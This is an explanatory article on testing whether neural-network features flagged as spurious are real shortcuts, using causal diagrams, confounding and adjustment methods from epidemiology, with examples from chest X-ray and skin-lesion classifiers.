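# Testing whether features flagged as spurious are real shortcuts, with causal methods from epidemiology

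## How features come to be called spurious, and the causal terms needed to test the label

Interpretability researchers examine the internal activity of neural networks to learn what the networks compute. They look in particular for features, which are directions, single neurons or learned units whose activity they interpret as representing something in the input. When a feature's activity varies with the hospital an X-ray came from, the topic of a text or a person's demographic group, researchers often call it "spurious" or "confounded". The label suggests that the network gets its answers for a bad reason, and developers may retrain or edit the network because of it. Whether the label is right is largely a causal question, and epidemiology, the study of what causes disease in populations, has well-developed methods for such questions.

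The best-known case comes from chest X-rays. Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the token often looks different from one hospital to the next. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image classifiers on X-rays from different hospitals. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Because of this gap, ranking X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in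 Indiana. Heatmaps of network activity highlighted the metal token.

Retellings often omit that the heatmaps came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), for instance, describes the token as something the pneumonia model had learned to detect. The heatmaps show that the token reveals the hospital, but not whether the pneumonia network used the token. Zech and colleagues had better evidence that the network used the hospital itself. When they sampled the training data so that both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network did about equally well on images from those hospitals and from Indiana (0.739 and 0.732). When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from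 Indiana. But the token was only one of many clues to the hospital. In a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

### Four ways to flag a feature

A saliency map colours each part of an input by how much it contributes to an output. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, used such maps to compare two networks that diagnose HIV from brain scans. The patients were older than the healthy controls, with an average age of 51 against 45. The ordinary network's map highlighted areas near the ventricles and the cerebellum, which change with age. The other network, trained to ignore age, relied more on the precentral and postcentral gyri, where other studies have found changes in HIV patients. These maps show only which areas contribute to the diagnosis, so it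 is the analyst who infers that the areas near the ventricles reflect ageing and that the feature is therefore spurious.

Probes work on activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute, such as hospital or sex, from those numbers, and if it predicts well, the layer encodes the attribute. Zhao and colleagues ran a check of this sort too: a small predictor could read a healthy person's age from the ordinary network's features almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95) and from the age-blind network's features hardly at all (0.12). Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, bundle more than 20 detection methods into one audit toolkit, and they put the common idea in a formula. They look for cases where

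I(E; A | Y) > 0,

which means that the activations E still carry information about an attribute A for someone who already knows the label Y. That is a statement about what the network encodes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate encoding from reliance with the example of a model that screens résumés: it may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it.

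Concept activation vectors also relate a concept to the model's output. The analyst collects examples with and without the concept, say X-rays with and without a side marker, and fits a linear boundary between the model's activations for the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept. The analyst then measures how the score for a class, such as pneumonia, changes as the activations move slightly in that direction, and flags the concept if the score rises on most images. Both probes and concept vectors need labelled examples, so they can only find attributes somebody thought of in advance. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that both can also flag attributes a model never learned to use.

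Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without anyone having to guess them in advance. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Analysts name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and language models now do much of the naming. Fel and colleagues used an SAE to study pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain that shows up clearly on X-rays. Of the SAE's 12,288 features, they kept the 120 that best separated training images with pneumothorax from those without. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe each one and score it from 0 to 10 on whether it marked a cue that is not itself evidence of the disease. Thirty-eight features scored 8 or more. Feature 216 responded to chest drains, feature 6653 to the leads of a heart monitor,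 and feature 8510 to the top edge of the image, with its burned-in text and side markers. Feature 8510 is similar to the metal token but, unlike it, is a single feature inside a disease classifier.

The procedure so far had not involved the classifier's answers. Fel and colleagues then tested whether the classifier relied on the flagged features, but only as a group. They had built the training set so that every image with pneumothorax showed a drain and no other image did. The ordinary classifier got only 33.3% right in its worst group (for example, patients with pneumothorax and no drain), compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Penalising reliance on directions derived from the flagged features closed that gap, and in several versions more than closed it. The 38 flagged features therefore very probably included the shortcut, but the group test does not establish whether the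 classifier ever relied on feature 8510 in particular.

Some SAE studies also grade the explanations they use to name features. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives each explanation a validation F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature for pigtail catheters scores 0.95 and one for pacemakers 0.85. Another, explained as "Detecting changes post chest tube removal, particularly pneumothorax assessment", scores 0.86. A good score is a reason to trust an explanation, but this one covers both a treatment and a disease, and the score doesn't help an auditor decide whether to call the feature spurious.

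### Salient ImageNet

In the examples so far, one team or one language model decided what counted as spurious. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) decided by vote. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They divided visual attributes into core attributes, which are always part of the object, and spurious attributes, which tend to appear with the object but aren't part of it, like the fingers in pictures of band-aids.

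The features were neurons in the second-to-last layer of a network hardened against adversarial changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. The layer has 2,048 of them, too many to judge for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them. The importance of neuron j for class i was

(mean activity of neuron j on images the network assigns to class i) × (weight from neuron j to the score for class i).

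They took the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, and five workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged each of the 1,160 pairs of neuron and class.

The workers saw two panels. One showed the five images that most activated the neuron, out of those the network assigned to the class. Each image came with a heatmap and a version altered to increase the neuron's activity. The other panel described the class with its name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three ordinary photographs. The workers then said whether the highlighted region was on the main object, on a separate object or in the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious. This happened for 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs, spread over 93 classes, including all five features for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

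The workers could judge whether a patch of the image belonged to the object named by the class. They did not see images that barely activated the neuron, how often the attribute and the class occur together, or how the network's output changes when the region changes. Their judgments also depended on the wording of the question. The first version of the study asked whether the attribute could be removed without changing the label, and workers called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog without visible legs is still a dog. Singla and Feizi switched to asking whether the attribute is part of the object. They also point out that the method may miss cues with no location in the image, such as gender or race, because a heatmap cannot show them.

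Singla and Feizi tested reliance in a separate experiment, adding mild noise to the flagged regions and measuring how far an ordinary network's accuracy fell. For "drake", a class with 95.4% accuracy, noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on the core regions lowered it by at most 4.6. Noise on a spurious region lowered accuracy by 46 points for "wok" but only 1.5 for "bullet train", although the workers had labeled both features spurious.

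### The causal terms

Epidemiologists have long had to infer causes from non-randomised data, since no one can assign people to smoke for thirty years. An auditor with a trained model and a fixed set of hospital images faces much the same problem, so the same methods apply.

The basic distinction is between observing a value and setting it. Didelez, in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, writes P(Y | A = 1) for the probability of an outcome Y among cases where A equals 1, and P(Y | do(A = 1)) for its probability if someone set A to 1 for everybody. Suppose, to simplify, that one style of metal token appears on every Mount Sinai X-ray and nowhere else. The pneumonia rate among X-rays with that token is 34.2%. If technicians at NIH started using the same token, the rate there would stay at 1.2%, because the token doesn't cause pneumonia.

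A **spurious association** is a statistical link between two variables that does not come from one causing the other. Bell and Wang use the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both vary with the phase of the moon, so they vary together, but lighting up a beach will not move the water. The link is stable, and someone could predict the tide reasonably well from the brightness of the sky, so a spurious association need not be weak or unreliable.

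A **shortcut** is an attribute that a model relies on even though the attribute is only spuriously associated with the outcome. The usual two-variable example is Waterbirds, a benchmark in which classifiers must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds but often rely on whether the background is water or land.

A **causal diagram**, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), uses arrows between variables to show direct causes, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The diagram for the tide example has two arrows, from the moon's phase to the tide and from the moon's phase to the brightness. Didelez stresses that omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, since drawing it only allows for a direct effect, while omitting it means claiming there is none.

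Three positions in such a diagram matter most. The diagrams below all involve smoking, and the last column gives the result of holding the middle variable constant, for instance by comparing only people with the same value.

| Role of the middle variable | Diagram | Result of holding it constant |
|---|---|---|
| **Confounder**: a common cause of exposure and outcome | carrying a lighter ← smoking → lung cancer | The spurious link between lighters and cancer disappears |
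| **Mediator**: a step on the causal path | smoking → respiratory disease → death from COVID-19 | Part of the real effect of smoking disappears |
| **Collider**: a common effect of two variables | smoking → respiratory disease ← other lung problems | A link between smoking and the other problems appears where there was none |

The collider row is the least intuitive, so here is an example with made-up numbers. In a group of 400 people, half smoke and, independently, half have some other lung problem, so each of the four combinations has 100 people. The 300 people with at least one of the two all develop respiratory disease. Among them, half of the 200 smokers have the other lung problem, while all 100 non-smokers do. If the other problem is deadly, smoking will look protective among the sick. Didelez offers this as a plausible explanation for why a 2020 analysis of risk factors for COVID-19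 deaths, which adjusted for respiratory disease, seemed to show a benefit from smoking. Restricting a dataset to certain cases can cause the same bias as adjusting, since a dataset made up only of people with respiratory disease also holds the collider constant.

A **backdoor path** is a path between exposure and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the exposure. An example is "carrying a lighter ← smoking → lung cancer". While this path is open, carrying a lighter is associated with lung cancer even if lighters have no effect on cancer. Adjusting for smoking closes the path. A path through a collider is closed by default, and adjusting for the collider opens it.

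Didelez defines confounding but avoids defining "a confounder", because whether a variable confounds depends on the diagram and on what else the analysis adjusts for. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, the path lengthens to lighter ← smoking → tar → cancer, and an analyst can close it by adjusting for either smoking or tar. Once the analysis adjusts for one, the other no longer confounds.

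### Why "spurious" and "confounder" are not two words for one thing

In statistics, "spurious" describes an association between two variables, while "confounder" describes how a third variable relates to an exposure and an outcome. A spurious association can exist without a confounder, through chance or because of how the data were collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a dataset in which only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature.

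Machine learning has moved away from both meanings. Of the 287 papers on spurious correlations that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Others appealed to harm (80) or to what a human would use (53), and some papers fell into several groups. Formal definitions vary as well. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label but associated with it in the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects to definitions of this type because a spurious attribute can correlate perfectly with the label, as the drains did in the training set of Fel and colleagues. It instead defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to an attribute that is not relevant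 to solving the task in the intended way. Under this definition, if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would become relevant and the bird's plumage spurious, even though the arrows in the diagram would not change.

The meaning of "confounder" has shifted further. According to the same survey, most machine-learning research uses the word in a non-causal sense, and some papers use it for the shortcut attribute itself, such as the metal token. An epidemiologist would use it for whatever links the token to pneumonia, such as the mix of patients each hospital treats. In the survey's causal diagram of Waterbirds, the bird's characteristics cause both its habitat and its label, so the confounder in the epidemiological sense is the bird, which the classifier is supposed to look at. An engineer who was told to remove the confounder and understood the word in this sense would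 remove the bird instead of the background.

Zhao and colleagues worried that a network would guess an HIV diagnosis from signs of age in a brain scan, which is a shortcut problem. They define a confounder as a variable that affects both the input and the output of a study, which sounds closer to the definition in epidemiology. But their input is the scan and their output is the diagnosis. A scan does not cause HIV, so there is no effect of input on output for age to confound.

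Chest drains fit neither definition of "spurious" well. Doctors insert a drain because of pneumothorax, so the association is causal and, by the statistical definition, not spurious. Fel and colleagues still have good reason to want the classifier not to rely on drains. Zech and colleagues warn that a network which detects drains could miss patients who arrive in an emergency department untreated, and that a model exploiting common medical practice might even generalise well across hospitals. Someone who equates "spurious" with "fails to generalise" could therefore accept the feature as sound, and anyone looking for a common cause of the drain and the disease may find none, because the disease causes the drain.

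## Write the label as a causal claim and draw its diagram

Because "spurious" and "confounder" have many meanings, an auditor who receives a flagged feature has to work out what the flag means before testing it. Suppose an SAE feature in a pneumonia classifier responds to Mount Sinai's metal token, and an analyst has flagged it as spurious. The flag combines three claims, each of which can be false while the other two are true and would be refuted by different evidence.

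| Claim | Estimand | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Association claim**: the token and pneumonia go together in the data, but neither causes the other | The difference in pneumonia rate between images with and without the token, minus the part that the token causes | The two are unrelated in the data, or one of them affects the other |
| **Reliance claim**: the classifier's output depends on the feature | The average change in output when someone sets the feature to another value and lets the rest of the network run | The output stays the same |
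| **Meaning claim**: the feature encodes the token | The average change in the feature when someone adds or removes the token and alters nothing else in the image | The feature stays the same, or reacts just as strongly to other changes |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. Writing it down shows what a test has to measure. With A = 1 for images that have the token and Y = 1 for pneumonia, the estimand of the association claim is

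[P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)] − [P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0))].

In the simplified case where every Mount Sinai X-ray has the token and no NIH X-ray does, the first bracket is 33 points (34.2% − 1.2%) and the second is zero, so the whole difference is non-causal. But the formula only considers effects of the attribute on the outcome. Pneumothorax leads doctors to insert chest drains, and the formula would wrongly count the resulting association as non-causal, so the auditor has to consider effects in both directions.

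If all three claims hold, the token is a shortcut and the classifier uses it through this feature. If only the reliance claim fails, the classifier may still use the token through some other feature. If only the meaning claim fails, the classifier relies on this feature, but the feature has the wrong name. The feature might respond to the burned-in text beside the token instead.

### Pearl's three levels of causal question

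The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, sorts causal questions into three levels. The first covers what goes together in observed data (association), the second covers what happens when someone changes something (intervention), and the third covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different (counterfactuals). Evidence from one level does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request.

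- **Association.** An analyst collects prompts, notes whether the model refuses each one (y), and checks whether the activations h at some layer predict the refusals, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y). If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still play no part in producing refusals, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both h and y.
- **Intervention.** The analyst replaces h with a fixed value h̃, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). A difference means that changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts. Other parts of the network might have the same effect, and the result may not carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal.
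- **Counterfactual.** The analyst takes one prompt that jailbroke the model and asks what change in the activations would have made the model refuse it. The answer covers that single run. Extending it to other prompts requires a causal model of how the network's parts interact.

Counterfactual claims are easier to test on networks than on patients. A patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. This is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (Bulbulia, *Methods in Causal Inference Part 1*, a tutorial on causal diagrams). Anyone with a network's weights can run the same prompt with and without a change and see both outcomes. But Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about networks hard to verify. For instance, whether a component was necessary for an output depends on what the analyst holds fixed elsewhere in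 the network.

A flag has only associational evidence if it rests on a probe or on a name that a language model gave to an SAE feature. The claim that a model relies on the feature is about an intervention. Joshi and colleagues place the claim about what the feature means at a higher level still, because a feature can blend things that always change together in the data. If every image with the token also comes from the same make of scanner, those images can't be used to tell whether the feature represents the token or the scanner, however many there are. Adding the token to images from other scanners would separate the two, though the feature might still respond to something else the edit introduced.

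Such mismatches seem to be common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They had to infer each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects wording more than how many findings are wrong.

### One diagram for the data and the model

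An auditor can test the reliance claim by changing the network. The association claim is about hospitals and patients, and the auditor usually has only a fixed set of images with which to assess it. A causal diagram supplies the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about that claim from those images.

In the diagram for the token, the true condition has an arrow to the image, because pneumonia clouds the lungs. It also has an arrow to the recorded label, which is a separate variable because the radiologist or text-mining program that produced it may have made mistakes. The token has an arrow to the image too, and the hospital has an arrow to the token, because the hospital determines which token the technicians use.

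Three more arrows start at the hospital, which here means the site together with the people it serves. One goes to the condition, because hospitals treat different patients. Another goes straight to the image, because scanners and image processing differ too, which is why Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of an image. The third goes to the label, because hospitals have their own reporting habits.

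The last part is the classifier. It receives the image, computes the feature, and produces an output from that feature and many others. All the arrows together are:

```
hospital → condition → image
hospital → token → image
hospital → image
hospital → label ← condition
image → feature → output
image → output
```

The final arrow represents every route through the network that bypasses the feature. The arrows inside the classifier are certain because they follow from the network's design, although training may have left some with no practical effect. The arrows between hospital, condition and label are assumptions about the world.

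The missing arrows are assumptions too. There is no arrow from token to condition because a piece of metal doesn't cause pneumonia. Leaving out an arrow from token to label means assuming that the token didn't influence whoever wrote the label. There is also no arrow from label to output because the classifier isn't given the label of a new image. Training labels shaped its weights, but the weights are the same for every image in the audit, so they don't need a variable. The link between hospital and condition may be much stronger in the training images than in the audit images, so the association claim should specify the dataset.

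The diagram also shows a problem with the common practice of naming a feature by looking only at the images that most activate it. The token and the condition both affect the image, which makes the image a collider, and the image in turn affects the feature. Bulbulia notes that conditioning on an effect of a collider can open the path through that collider, just as conditioning on the collider itself can. Selecting the top images conditions on the feature. If the feature responds to both tokens and cloudy lungs, its top images without a token will be especially likely to show pneumonia, even if the token and pneumonia are unrelated in the full dataset.

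### The confounder is usually outside the network

The feature mediates the token's effect on the output, because the token changes the image, the image changes the feature, and the feature changes the output. In the link between the token and pneumonia, the feature is a proxy that carries information about the token but causes neither the token nor the disease. The hospital confounds that link because it affects both the token and the disease.

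Many researchers would still call the feature a confounder because it correlates with both token and disease. Statisticians and epidemiologists used to define confounders similarly, as variables associated with the exposure and, given the exposure, with the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, show why this definition fails. Suppose some technicians use their own tokens and also tag many scans as urgent. Frail patients are also more likely to get the urgent tag and to have pneumonia, but the technicians' shifts are unrelated to frailty. The urgent tag is then associated with both the token and pneumonia, although the token and pneumonia are unrelated to each other. Because the tag is a collider, adjusting for it creates a false association between them. Epidemiologists call this M-bias, after the shape of the diagram.

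VanderWeele and Shpitser compare six definitions of a confounder against two requirements. Adjusting for all the confounders should remove confounding, and each confounder should help to remove or reduce it in some analysis. They choose to define a confounder as a pre-exposure variable that belongs to some minimally sufficient adjustment set. A set is minimally sufficient if adjusting for all of it removes confounding but adjusting for only part of it does not. In the token diagram, the hospital alone is such a set. The feature cannot belong to one, because the classifier computes it from an image that already includes the token.

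They also reject defining a confounder as any variable that blocks a backdoor path, though this may seem the most natural definition to someone looking at a diagram. In their counterexample, C₁ affects the exposure, the outcome and C₂, and C₂ also affects the exposure. The true effect is 0.25, and the unadjusted estimate is 0.266. Adjusting for C₂ alone blocks one of the backdoor paths but moves the estimate further from the truth, to 0.269. An auditor who adjusts for a stand-in for the hospital, such as the scanner model, could increase the bias in the same way.

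Some stand-ins reduce the bias but cannot remove it, and VanderWeele and Shpitser call these "surrogate confounders". A feature could be one, for example, in a study of a treatment that doctors start after the X-ray, with no record of which hospital each patient attended. A feature that reveals the hospital would come before the treatment and might remove part of the confounding.

A feature can also be an ordinary confounder if the question is about the network itself. Suppose an auditor wants to know, from observation alone, how the token feature affects the output. If a feature in an earlier layer influences both, it confounds that relationship. So an auditor has to name the exposure and the outcome before calling anything a confounder.

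### Four versions of the diagram

Quite different causal structures can produce the same flag, and each makes some associations disappear in particular comparisons. In the table, "a blind model" means one whose output would not change if the hospital's influence on the image changed.

| Structure | Diagram | Association that should vanish | Where it should vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | token ← hospital → condition | Token and condition | Among images from the same hospital |
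| Selection | token → inclusion in the data ← condition | Token and condition | In the full population, before the selection |
| The label causes the input | label → image ← hospital | Hospital and the output of a blind model | Among images with the same label |
| Biased label | condition → label ← hospital | Hospital and the output of a blind model | Among images with the same true condition, but not necessarily the same label |

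**Common cause.** If the hospital explains the link between the token and pneumonia, the link disappears within each hospital. Checking this requires hospitals where some images have the token and others don't, which epidemiologists call positivity. The check also cannot tell a common cause from a chain. If people with pneumonia seek out Mount Sinai, the path becomes condition → hospital → token. Holding the hospital constant removes the link in both cases, but in the chain pneumonia indirectly causes the token. The association claim would then be false, although nobody would want the classifier to rely on the token.

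**Selection.** *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) gives the example of a dataset that only includes films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating become associated in the dataset, even if they aren't associated among films in general. An auditor who looks for a common cause may find none. To test whether selection explains the association, the auditor needs some of the films that the dataset left out.

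**The label causes the input.** An X-ray looks the way it does partly because of the disease. Veitch and colleagues call predicting the disease from it an anti-causal problem, since the prediction runs from effect to cause. A product review is the opposite case if the task is to predict how many readers will vote it helpful, because they vote after reading the text. In both cases Veitch and colleagues want a predictor f that is counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z, such as the hospital or the sentiment of a review:

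f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z. Nobody can observe both versions of a natural image, so they work out what such a predictor would look like in ordinary data.

For anti-causal problems, the output should be independent of Z among cases with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The comparison has to be within labels because the label can itself be associated with Z, as it is in the hospital data. A perfect pneumonia classifier that ignored the hospital would still flag 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH, because those are the pneumonia rates. Its output would be strongly associated with the hospital overall, but not among patients with the same diagnosis.

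For the reviews, the right comparison depends on how the association arose. Suppose book reviews tend to be positive and people who buy books are also generous with helpful votes. Product type is then a common cause of sentiment and votes, and the output of an invariant predictor should be independent of sentiment across all the reviews, f(X) ⊥ Z. Comparing reviews with the same number of votes would be a mistake, because votes depend on both the text and the product type and are therefore a collider. If the association instead comes from selection, and sentiment adds nothing useful for predicting votes, the right comparison is again within labels.

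Veitch and colleagues tested whether the choice matters by training text classifiers with a penalty for violating one of the two independences. In one experiment with an anti-causal structure, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that the altered words carried information about the rating. They then swapped the alterations and counted how often the predicted label flipped. The penalty that matched the diagram lowered the flip rate to 1.4%. The mismatched penalty lowered it to no less than 2.8% and greatly reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal experiment, on reviews with natural wording, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment than no penalty did.

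An auditor who uses these independences as tests can be misled in two ways. A model can pass without being invariant, because changing the hospital could raise some images' scores and lower others' while leaving the distribution of scores the same at every hospital. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the flagged attribute. The hospital affects both the token and the rest of the image, so a classifier that ignored the token but picked up on the scanner would still score images with and without the token differently. Veitch and colleagues name such common causes as the main limitation of their method. In the token audit, a failed test would be a reason to suspect that the classifier uses information about the hospital, but it wouldn't show that the classifier uses the token.

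Comparing images with the same label can mislead if the label is biased. Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. The first hospital labels only those 100 as pneumonia, while the second also gives that label to 100 healthy people. A classifier that detects pneumonia perfectly and ignores the hospital will flag all of the labeled cases at the first hospital but only half at the second, so it will appear to rely on the hospital. Comparing all patients gives the right answer here, because the classifier flags 10% at each hospital. If the true pneumonia rates also differed, neither comparison would be reliable, and the auditor would need better labels, perhaps from radiologists who re-read a sample without knowing which hospital each image came from.

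Any method that conditions on the label has this weakness, including the formula I(E; A | Y) > 0 from the toolkit of Cajas and colleagues. If staff write "pneumothorax" because they see a drain, the drain is both an effect of the disease and a cause of the recorded label. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) models data with many prediction tasks, where the same underlying factor can be causal for one task and spurious for another. Anyone who flags a feature should therefore state whether the flag concerns the disease or the recorded label.

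### Screening a dataset for potential shortcuts

Part of this work can happen before anyone trains a classifier. G-AUDIT is a screening tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with the US Food and Drug Administration. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, and ICT&health reported on it in July 2026 in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*. G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is how informative the attribute is about the label, and detectability is how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the input. If an attribute scores high on both, a classifier could detect it and use it to predict the label.

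Like Veitch and colleagues, Drenkow and colleagues must choose whether to condition on the label. If the label causes the input, a network might predict an attribute just by recognising the disease, so they train a separate network for each value of the label. If the input causes the label, they don't condition on the label, because it is then a collider, as death is when trauma and disease both raise mortality.

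In a set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the highest-risk attributes were the year of collection and the height and width of the original image.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The audit had resized every photograph to the same dimensions, so the network must have predicted the original height and width from other traces, probably of the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried no information about malignancy in this dataset. Since a utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, Drenkow and colleagues also inserted an artificial mark whose link to the label they could control, trained classifiers on the altered images, and tested them on images where the link was reversed. When the mark's utility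 matched that of the riskiest real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. They treat this as an approximate worst case, because the artificial mark was perfectly detectable.

They also applied the tool to doctors' notes, to recognise stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A classifier that used specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

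In the diagram, the tool measures the links between attribute and label and between attribute and image. It has no access to the feature or the output, so it cannot test the reliance or meaning claims. It also covers only recorded attributes. It doesn't settle the association claim either, because a genuine sign of disease would also score high on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues describe its results as hypotheses that experts still have to judge. To test reliance, an auditor needs evidence about a model's behaviour. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a skin-lesion model that produced 40% more false positives when the image showed marks clinicians had drawn on the skin.

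Experts can apply their judgment before any scoring. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of the tool, ranked the source of the data as the greatest concern in another skin-lesion collection, ahead of skin tone, rulers and ink markings. It left out the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location because they are clinically relevant. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a set of medical questions about images, treats tubes, implants and other devices as a shortcut risk only if they give away the answer in a way that bypasses the intended reasoning. It describes the filtered set as "shortcut-mitigated rather than shortcut-free".

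### The choice of variables

A more basic objection is that someone has to choose the variables before causal methods can be applied, and no causal method can make that choice. Setting the variable "hospital", for example, could mean transferring the patient, replacing the scanner, swapping the token or having different staff write the label. These interventions have different effects, but a diagram with a single box for the hospital merges them. Choosing different variables could change the verdict, so the formal method may only make a personal judgment look objective.

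The objection is right that this judgment belongs to the analyst. Veitch and colleagues themselves say that the analyst decides whether a dependence counts as spurious, based on the intended use. But an auditor can write the judgment down so that others can repeat it, by describing each variable in plain language, saying what would count as changing it, labelling a sample of images by that description, and publishing the labels. Someone who disagrees can then label the same images and see where the definitions differ. Singla and Feizi, for instance, reported how they reworded the question for their crowd workers, so readers can judge how much the wording mattered. Two teams could still follow the same instructions and agree on a useless variable, but disclosure gives critics something specific to test.

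When people disagree about the arrows, Bulbulia recommends drawing several diagrams and running an analysis for each one that permits it. The rulers in skin photographs are a good candidate for this. ICT&health describes two clinics, one of which mostly saw patients at high risk of skin cancer, and says that one clinic regularly used rulers to track how lesions grew. If its staff put a ruler in every photograph, the clinic explains the link between rulers and cancer. If they used one only when a lesion worried them, the diagram also needs an arrow from the lesion to the ruler, and the link would persist among photographs from that clinic. An auditor can check those photographs for the link and ask the staff when they use a ruler.

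## Adjust for the suspected common cause

Comparing photographs from a single clinic, as in the ruler example, is the simplest form of adjustment. To combine the results from several clinics, an auditor can use the backdoor adjustment formula:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c), summed over all values c.

A is the exposure, Y is the outcome and C is the common cause. The auditor finds the rate of Y at each level of C among cases with A = a, then averages those rates, weighting each by that level's share of the whole dataset. The ordinary rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is confounded because it weights the same rates by each level's share of the cases with A = a instead.

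In a made-up example, two hospitals each took 1,000 chest X-rays. Both used the same kind of metal token, but one of them, North, used it far more often.

| Hospital | Images with token | Images without token | Pneumonia rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 30% |
| South | 100 | 900 | 2% |

Within each hospital, the token is not associated with pneumonia. But if the auditor pools the images, 26.9% of those with the token show pneumonia (242 of 900), compared with 7.1% of those without it (78 of 1,100). The formula gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16% for both groups, so the gap disappears.

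### Stratification, matching, weighting and regression

The calculation above is called **stratification**. It works well when C has only a few levels. If C consists of ten yes-or-no variables, it has 1,024 levels, and many of them will contain few images or none.

**Matching** pairs each image that has the token with one from the same hospital that doesn't, and discards the rest. North has only 200 images without the token, so it supplies 200 pairs, and South supplies 100. The pneumonia rate is 20.7% both with and without the token, so the gap is zero again. The rate is no longer 16% because two thirds of the matched images come from North, and the result applies only to the matched images. With many variables, exact matches are rare, so analysts accept near ones, and the remaining differences can still confound the comparison.

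**Inverse probability weighting** keeps every image but weights each one by 1 divided by the probability of its actual exposure, given its hospital. At North, images with the token get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and those without it get 1/0.2 = 5. At South, the weights are 10 and 1.11. Each of the four groups then counts as 1,000 images, as if a coin toss had decided which images got the token at both hospitals, and the weighted pneumonia rate is 16% with or without the token. In real data, the analyst usually has to estimate the probabilities with a model, which may be wrong. Large weights can also make the result depend on very few images. If only one image from South had the token, its weight would be 1,000, and that one patient's diagnosis would count for half of the estimated pneumonia rate with the token.

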